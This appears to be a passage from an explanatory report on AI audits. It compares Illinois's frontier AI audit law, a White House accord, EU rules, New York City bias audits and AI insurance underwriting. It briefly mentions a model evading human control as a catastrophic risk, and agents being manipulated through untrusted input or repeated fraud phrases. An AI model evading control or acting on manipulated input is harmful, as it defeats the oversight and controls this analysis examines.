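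Suppose 100 retailers must have an auditor examine their approval steps, and 20 of the retailers break the rules. The auditors catch 14 of the 20 and never accuse a retailer that complies. The regulator receives 14 critical reports and 86 clean ones, and six of the clean reports are wrong.

A clean report is useful but not conclusive evidence of compliance. It lowers the chance that a retailer breaks the rules from 20 percent to 7 percent, so the regulator can reasonably inspect that retailer less often but should not stop altogether. If officials visited ten of the 86 retailers at random, they would have slightly better than even odds of finding at least one of the six rule-breakers, and would begin to learn how much the auditors miss.

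Opening an inquiry requires much less certainty, because asking a question takes little effort. If the report lists the three-week outage in March, the regulator can ask what happened to the 700 refunds that went out without approval. A disclaimer, a missing report or a sudden change of auditor is also a good reason to write to the company. But Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. If every disclosed fault led to a fine, companies would look for auditors who disclose less. A regulator can reduce this problem by being more lenient about faults that a company reported and fixed.

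An audit error does the most damage when permission depends on the audit. If only retailers with clean reports may use refund agents, the auditor in effect makes the regulator's decision. The 86 retailers with clean reports go ahead, including six that break the rules and can now cite an approval. The auditor is also under more pressure, because a bad report closes down part of the client's business. Making the audit a condition doesn't make the report better evidence, so the regulator needs stricter rules on who may write it and a quick way to withdraw an approval.

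### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 elementary calculations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish some basic facts and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an audit. The retailer is outside the law because it did not train the model.

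The Illinois General Assembly also limited the law to catastrophic risks. These involve a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If a model stole $500 from each of a million people, the total loss of $500 million would fall below the property threshold.

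Each covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other topics, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, so a developer may be able to use much the same framework in all three states. The main addition in Illinois is the audit requirement.

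The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework section of the law, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. It also lists the audit methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

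The audit covers only Section 10, which deals with frameworks, published reports and misleading statements, although Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole law. The duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A developer could therefore report an incident two weeks late and still get a clean audit. A good auditor might notice, since the framework has to cover incident response, but the law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer met the deadline.

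The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify reasonable or limited assurance, and an accountant who follows ISAE 3000 can offer either. One developer's auditor might test hundreds of records while another's mostly interviews managers, and both could report substantial compliance. Developers must hire an auditor each year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first meet the size test if that is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, but the developer must publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report.

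Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still choose its auditor and keep the same one indefinitely. The rules also don't explicitly ban auditors from auditing a framework they helped write. Professional standards might forbid this, but they may not bind auditors who aren't accountants. No state body has to approve auditors or recheck their work.

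The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors fairly generous access. An auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a conclusion that the developer disputes a year later.

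A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and it is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their second level to cost. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to buy a thorough audit, though a developer that openly refused would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

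### What the Illinois audit leaves out

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and the developer decides most of what that framework requires. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that helps a novice with half the steps in making a pathogen, and another sets its threshold at nine-tenths. Both would pass if they followed their frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly expects developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the auditor only has to establish that the review took place as the framework describes, and need not agree with its conclusion.

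Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance and adequacy reviews applies to Illinois audits. A regulator can infer from a clean audit that the developer probably keeps its promises, which matters because a developer that ignores its own rules is unlikely to be safe. To learn whether the promises are good enough, the regulator has to read the framework and consult someone who can judge it. The law partly addresses adequacy by requiring frameworks to describe how outside parties assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, but the developer decides how much outside assessment there will be.

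The other weakness is that the state may see only a redacted audit report. A developer must send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but it can first remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the state asks for access, it again receives a redacted report. The developer must describe and justify each kind of redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

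The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected that officials would sometimes hold the full report, because it exempted "any unredacted version" in their possession from public-records requests. But it did not give them an explicit right to obtain one. The attorney general can probably demand the full report in an investigation or a lawsuit, but a regulator who has to open an investigation to get it can't use it to decide whether to investigate. This gap seems to matter in light of the October report on Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

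Some trade groups opposed the audit requirement as premature. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in its own AI law, the RAISE Act, but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

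The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the audit is feasible because it is narrow. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, but an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement gives firms a reason to hire specialists and develop methods. The center wants Illinois to issue guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

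This is a good argument for starting with a modest audit. The lack of standards is a weaker objection than it sounds, because auditors rarely develop standards for work that nobody buys. The argument is less convincing as a prediction that the audits will improve. Only a few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so an audit firm that annoys one of them loses a large part of the market. The center concedes that vague frameworks "cannot be meaningfully audited", and a developer that expects to be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to keep it vague. Illinois could help at almost no cost by asking auditors to list the vague commitments, as Homewood and colleagues proposed.

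### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six frontier AI companies and President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. If the companies keep the promise they made, they will hire auditors more than a year before the Illinois requirement begins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

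The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists them:

| Date | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set the minimum standards that those controls must meet |
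| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls being audited. This is workable, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing and could spend January planning. But a company that chooses its auditor before its criteria can discuss with the auditor which criteria would be easy to meet.

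The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the companies promised an outside assessment of whether their controls work. The White House statement in December referred to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor of controls might examine six months of records and write a report, whereas an auditor monitoring a model has to watch it all the time. A company could sign a contract for either and say that it had kept its promise.

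Desai's main objection is that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. A firm could even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Schellman would benefit from such rules because it already holds accreditations that many possible competitors lack. But the accord does have this gap, and the rules in SB 315, though thin, go further.

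Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor might be breaking consumer-protection law, which bans deceptive claims, but an agency would have to be willing to bring a case. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters the accord was a start, and Mascellino notes that the text leaves room for later legislation.

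A regulator can conclude very little from a company's meeting the December deadline. The external auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so officials may never read them. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The accord is a voluntary promise and contains no such requirement.

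### Market access in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a company can't sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union until it has completed a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which toys and electrical goods sold in Europe also carry. In some cases, the assessment must involve a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants.

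| What the company sells | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | The company itself | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition | The company itself if it has fully applied the official standards, otherwise a notified body | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product, often a notified body | From 2 August 2028 |
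| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The company, with outside evaluators if it follows the voluntary code; the Commission can also run its own tests | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Most companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems will therefore assess their own compliance. A CE mark on software that screens job applicants shows only that the seller has declared it compliant, not that anyone independent has checked it. The lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks of such systems, so it made sense to limit their role at first. American trade groups opposed SB 315 for a similar reason. The EU chose to let companies certify themselves until certifiers gained more experience, while Illinois chose to create demand for audits and wait for auditors to meet it.

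When a notified body takes part, it examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, can run its own tests, and may get access to the trained model if other methods of verification have proved insufficient. It keeps checking the quality system after issuing a certificate. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. A regulator can infer much more from such a certificate than from a company's own declaration, as long as the company reports changes to the system.

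Under the Act, a national authority can act against a high-risk system even after a conformity assessment. If the authority finds that the system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the company to fix the problem or withdraw the system. This is a sensible way to use an audit as a condition of market access, because the regulator can still disagree with the result. This approach only works if the authority has its own evidence, such as incident reports or complaints.

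The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer of such a model must test it and reduce serious risks. Most large developers have signed the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties, though Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, a developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

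The exception for a failed search is realistic but easy to exploit. If a developer offers poor access and only two weeks, good evaluators may decline, and the developer can truthfully report that it found nobody. The outside evaluators also assess models and don't audit companies. If they find that a model helps with cyberattacks, there may be no independent check on whether the developer then follows its own procedures.

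Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. A developer has more reason to take an evaluator's warning seriously if the Commission can test the same model and fine it that much.

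### Legal protection for companies that pass

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggested that governments set safety goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an optional version that would reward developers for volunteering. Those certified by an authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California legislators considered a related idea in Senate Bill 813 (2025), an early version of which would have given certified developers a defence in cases of personal injury and property damage.

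Supporters point out that courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for an AI developer. A company can spend heavily on safety and still lose a lawsuit because a jury thinks it should have done something else. Legal protection would give companies a clear standard to meet and a strong reason to let auditors in voluntarily. Private bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature, and a government could withdraw the licence of any body that became too lenient.

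The main counterargument is that lawsuits make companies careful about risks that no standard covers yet. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and a new safeguard that costs $2 million would cut this by $6 million. If the developer can be sued, it will buy the safeguard and save $4 million. If a certificate shields it completely from liability and the certifier's criteria don't mention the safeguard, it would spend $2 million and save nothing. Without the safeguard, victims bear $6 million in harm that the developer could have prevented for $2 million.

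Competition between certifiers adds to the problem. Developers would prefer the body that certified them most easily, and the legal protection would make each certificate far more valuable than an ordinary audit report. The government would have to identify overly lenient bodies, which requires the same expertise it was trying to get from private bodies.

The kind of legal protection a certified developer receives matters as much as whether it receives any. With complete immunity, a certificate counts as proof that the developer was careful. With a "rebuttable presumption", the certificate is evidence, and the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person shows otherwise. A presumption fits what audits can establish much better, but it is hard for the injured person to overturn because the documents that might help are inside the company.

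American law on medical devices already ties a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits to the depth of the review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a quick review, which took officials about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims for devices that had passed the most rigorous review, which took about 1,200 hours. By that logic, an AI developer whose certificate rests on a few weeks of limited testing should get little protection. The case for protection is weaker still because government officials review medical devices, and the manufacturer can't replace them with someone more agreeable.

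The Illinois General Assembly offered no protection of this kind. Its law leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so an injured person can still sue after a clean audit, though not over violations of the law itself. A narrow presumption might be a reasonable next step for claims that an auditor can check thoroughly, such as whether a developer had a working limit on a dangerous tool on the day someone was hurt. Audit evidence for a general claim that a model is safe is too weak to justify taking away anyone's right to sue.

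### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of AI tools used in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

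The central figure in the audit is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though this would give evidence to anyone suing for discrimination.

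An employer can also often rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each receives applications from 200 men and 200 women. At the first, the tool advances 100 men and 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1. At the second, it advances 100 men and 60 women, a ratio of 0.6. Across both employers, it advances 200 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.8. The second employer can publish that pooled figure, which does not show applicants that women there do much worse than men.

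In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The 18 reports would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 of the employers used such a tool, but only 9 percent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

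Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had good reason to stop using a tool or decide that the law didn't apply to it. A reader who saw only the published reports would conclude that bias in hiring software was rare, and would have no way to check. The same selection bias affects any system in which companies can decide, after seeing the likely result, whether they need an audit.

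The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law, covering the law's first two years. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. Applicants would also rarely know that software had rejected them, let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

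The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. None had been proved, but the large difference illustrates how much a regulator can gain from having someone recheck a small sample, as the researchers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

Local Law 144 produced some public audits that would not otherwise exist and gave audit firms practice. But it provided poor evidence about compliance, because a missing audit did not necessarily mean a violation, and the department rarely followed up on missing audits. Illinois avoids the first problem by using thresholds for computing power and revenue, which outsiders can roughly estimate. It has not yet shown that it will follow up when audits are missing.

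### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits on a larger scale. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, such as harm to minors, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission named the first 19 of these services in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, X, Amazon's store and Google Search. Auditors must examine the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see, although the law isn't specifically about AI.

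The rules are stricter than those in Illinois in several respects. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance. They can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and they can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. A platform can remove confidential passages from the published report, but it must then send the complete version to the Commission and the responsible national regulator. The Illinois attorney general has no explicit right to receive the complete version.

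For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and then gives an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty out of dozens gets the same overall opinion as one that failed half of them. A regulator has to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The audit therefore formally triggers action, which audits under Local Law 144 never did.

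The first reports appeared in late 2024, most of them by the four largest accounting firms. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An accountant might defend this, since the Commission could soon decide what the duty meant and prove the auditor wrong. But it is awkward for a regulator, who gets no conclusion on the questions that already look serious.

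The criteria were also a problem. An auditor can easily check whether a platform offers a way to report illegal posts, but it is much harder to decide whether the platform's measures against a risk such as the spread of disinformation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the law requires. The law contains no number or test for this, so platforms give auditors the benchmarks they used themselves. A positive conclusion may then mean little more than that a platform met its own definition of reasonable, much as a developer in Illinois can pass by following its own framework. A second auditor could apply a stricter benchmark to the same evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

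The Commission did not need the annual audits to start acting against several platforms. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed, and in December 2025 fined the company 120 million euros over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In April 2024, it opened a case against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok had launched that version two weeks earlier without first assessing the risks, and it agreed that August to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. An annual audit would not have covered the feature until months later.

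## How insurers use audits

An insurer that relies on a wrong audit report has to pay for the mistake, whereas a regulator may overlook a violation. The retailer's insurer can use the report to decide whether to cover the refund agent, set the price, write the conditions, check on the agent during the year and settle a claim. A clean report for January to June is useful evidence when deciding whether to cover the agent, but much weaker evidence in a dispute about a loss in October.

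Trout and colleagues give the fullest account of how insurers could use audits, though they have a stake in the subject. Four people on the title page, including Trout, work for AIUC, a certifier that also sells insurance. The footnote disclosing this gives the number as three. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of their account is a proposal, because few insurers have sold AI policies for long.

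### What policies exclude

Most losses from AI agents currently fall under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. For example, if the retailer's agent leaked customer data, the retailer might claim on a cyber policy whose price did not reflect that risk. Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from these policies.

Verisk writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions, described in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Under the broadest, a general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, that arises from generative AI. This exclusion would apply if the retailer's AI agent gave a customer dangerous advice about a heater and the house burned down. It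 doesn't affect wrongly paid refunds, because general liability insurance covers harm to others, not a company's own lost money.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional errors. The law firm Jones Day's advice to policyholders, *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, quotes a definition of AI broad enough to include almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations. The exclusion even applies when a company fails to notice that someone else's content was made with AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An excellent audit report can't restore cover that such a clause removes, though it might help the retailer negotiate the clause away at renewal.

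Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the Verisk forms. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover to companies that lose it elsewhere, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many were doing so. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it.

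### What AI policies cover, and on what evidence

Policies that expressly cover AI are called "affirmative". The insurers that sell them ask for very different evidence.

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs the performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers. The evidence is mostly measurement, because whether a fraud filter meets a guarantee to catch 95 percent of fraud depends on how much it catches. Armilla covers a wider range of failures, including when an AI agent makes a wrong decision or fails to pass a case to a human. It pays up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. According to its profile at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, Armilla bases its underwriting on independent model evaluations and audits.

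AIUC ties its cover to the AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for such agents. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, and ElevenLabs says the results persuaded insurers to offer cover. Even if 5,000 simulations had been chosen at random and the agents had passed them all, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06 percent. The company's platform runs more than three million agents, so that rate would mean up to 1,800 failures if each agent took one call. Customers also give their agents their own instructions and tools, so an insurer would want to know how far the tests covered those differences.

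Testudo promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". It does not insure developers, or vendors that modify a foundation model to build their own system. This exclusion might also apply to a retailer that had trained its agent further on 20,000 complaints, so the retailer should ask before buying.

Cowbell will sell a standalone AI liability policy to smaller American businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) mentions no audit requirement, but an audit could still matter because the policy pays for an "AI Incident", which includes an agent acting without a required approval. If the retailer's agent paid a $400 refund without asking anyone, the retailer's approval rule would help establish that the loss is covered. Five refunds of $90 would break no rule, so the retailer would have to show that they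 meet another part of the definition, such as manipulation by an outsider.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to depend less on occasional audits. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would learn much more from this monitoring than from an annual report, but it would also be insuring against the failures of its own blocking software.

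Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, mapped this market in detail. They listed 55 threats, such as invented facts, poisoned data and deepfake fraud, and 26 policies, policy additions and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether public material showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. They found a position in 461 cases:

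| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear ("silent") | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7 percent is an upper bound on what insurers expressly cover. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if marketing material named it or used a broad enough phrase, without seeing the policies. This favours insurers that advertise broadly. By this count, AIUC covers 44 of the 55 threats and aiSure only 12, but a buyer can't conclude that AIUC would pay more claims. Many of the threats overlap, and no insurer has published loss records for its AI policies that would show how claims turned out.

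The same team compared the threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may still cause many losses, since a gradual decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

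### Deciding whether to offer cover

An underwriter can use a certificate to sort applications quickly and turn away companies that fall below a minimum. Trout and colleagues prefer audits to questionnaires because applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They also want certificates to depend on test scores. An underwriter learns more from how many attacks got through than from whether an agent has a defence against manipulation. By their comparison, AIUC-1 is the only one of four leading standards that requires such scores. The comparison serves AIUC's interests, but it also lists AIUC-1's drawbacks: the standard is rigid and burdensome, and it changes often.

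An insurer needs to know what job an agent will do as well as whether it passed an audit, because the same certified agent could cause much smaller losses summarising documents for a law firm than trading shares. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues that an insurer can price cover for an agent only if the agent has a defined role and limited permissions, since otherwise its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it may do next.

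The underwriter can use the audit report to find out what that role is. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and what powers the person responsible for it holds. They also cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should never have more than two of these three abilities:

- process input from people it has no reason to trust;
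- see private data;
- communicate with the outside world or make important changes.

The retailer's agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds, so it has all three. An underwriter could reasonably require the approval step as a partial remedy, or refuse to insure an agent that could also change the bank account a refund is sent to.

Insurers that reuse their cyber checks for AI may examine the wrong controls. According to Kenneally, cited in Hinton, standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, but it is plausible that controls against break-ins would not stop an agent that misuses its own valid login.

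### Setting the price and the limit

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with expected loss:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments account for the system's design, the industry and accumulation risk. Suppose performance tests suggest that the retailer's agent wrongly pays one refund in 1,000, at an average of $200. If the agent pays 73,000 refunds a year, the insurer would expect 73 wrong ones, costing $14,600. With no adjustments and a margin of 10 percent of the premium, it would charge about $16,200.

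Insurers often know only whether a company passed or failed its audit. Suppose 100 companies use AI agents, and each could have a $1 million claim. Half are safer, with a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, and half are riskier, with a 10 percent chance. The expected annual loss is $20,000 for a safer company and $100,000 for a riskier one, for an average of $60,000. An audit passes 90 percent of the safer companies and 40 percent of the riskier ones.

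| Audit result | Safer companies | Riskier companies | Expected loss per company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 45 | 20 | $44,600 |
| Fail | 5 | 30 | $88,600 |
| All | 50 | 50 | $60,000 |

The figure for companies that pass is (45 × $20,000 + 20 × $100,000) / 65, or about $44,600. This is about 26 percent below the average, so the insurer could offer a discount of that size. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and premiums for nuclear plants vary by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports.

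If the audit passed everyone, the expected loss of a certified company would return to $60,000 and the insurer would learn nothing from the certificate. A gradual decline in the audit's accuracy is harder to notice. Suppose riskier companies learn what the auditor looks for, and 70 percent of them now pass. The expected loss of a certified company rises to $55,000. An insurer that still assumes $44,600 underestimates its losses by about $10,400 per policy. It might notice the overall pass rate rising from 65 to 80 percent, but the rate would also rise if companies had become safer. An insurer should therefore ask certifiers how many applicants they fail, and why.

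The example also shows why insurers sell many small policies without an audit. A safer company has a 90 percent chance of the lower price and a 10 percent chance of the higher one, so it pays about $49,000 on average. That is $11,000 less than a flat price of $60,000, so the company would not pay more than $11,000 for an audit just to lower its premium. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for a frontier developer costs at least $300,000. If the possible claim were $100 million instead of $1 million, the saving would be $1.1 million, which could cover even an expensive audit.

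A graded audit result would help insurers more than a simple pass. American property insurers use a schedule that scores a community's ability to fight fires from 0 to 105.5, based on factors such as water supply and firefighter training. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents. An insurer could then charge more to cover an agent that barely passed than one that stopped almost every attack, and companies would have a reason to keep improving their agents after passing.

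A policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, depends more on the worst plausible loss than on the average one. Suppose the auditor confirms that the payment software stops refunds once they total $50,000 in a day, and that staff can switch off the agent within two days. The insurer can then estimate the worst loss from refunds at about $100,000. A tested cap gives the insurer a firmer figure than red-teaming, which Trout and colleagues recommend for this purpose.

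### Writing conditions and monitoring the agent

The insurer can discourage risky changes after the policy begins by making the audited control a condition of cover. If the retailer then raises the approval threshold from $100 to $300, the insurer may refuse its claim. Trout and colleagues describe audits as "contractual hooks" for denying claims and point to cyber insurance, where a lapsed or misdescribed security certificate can lead to a coverage dispute.

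A badly worded condition could make the policy nearly worthless to the retailer. If the policy requires an employee to approve every refund above $100, a software update that disables the approval step could endanger the retailer's claim, even though insurance exists partly to cover such failures. A better condition would require the retailer to report any outage of the approval step within a day and suspend large refunds until it is fixed. An auditor can check whether the retailer did both.

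The policy also has to define what counts as one loss. Suppose a fraudster uses the same phrase to obtain 120 refunds of $200 each, and the retailer bears the first $1,000 of every loss. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate loss, but $23,000 if all 120 count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what unites a series of errors, such as a single bad dataset. The parties would then need an investigation that can trace the errors to that dataset.

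Trout and colleagues propose much the same schedule as AIUC-1 for checks during the policy, with time between two rounds of auditing for the company to fix faults. A company that does not fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

In the longer run, they expect insurers to get data directly from model developers and cloud companies. A developer could report which model version the retailer uses, whether its content filter is on, and how often the agent takes important actions. The insurer might then learn of a model switch the day it happens, without relying on the retailer to mention it. However, the developer also has an interest in the result, because if its model caused the loss, the insurer may pay the retailer and then sue the developer to recover the money. The developer's records therefore need independent checks too.

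### Travelers v. International Control Services

A company can lose its cover if it describes a control wrongly in its application. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in early 2022. Its president signed a statement about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, besides a password. According to Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that the application listed email, remote access and servers among the systems this protected. Travelers issued a $1 million policy that began on 4 April.

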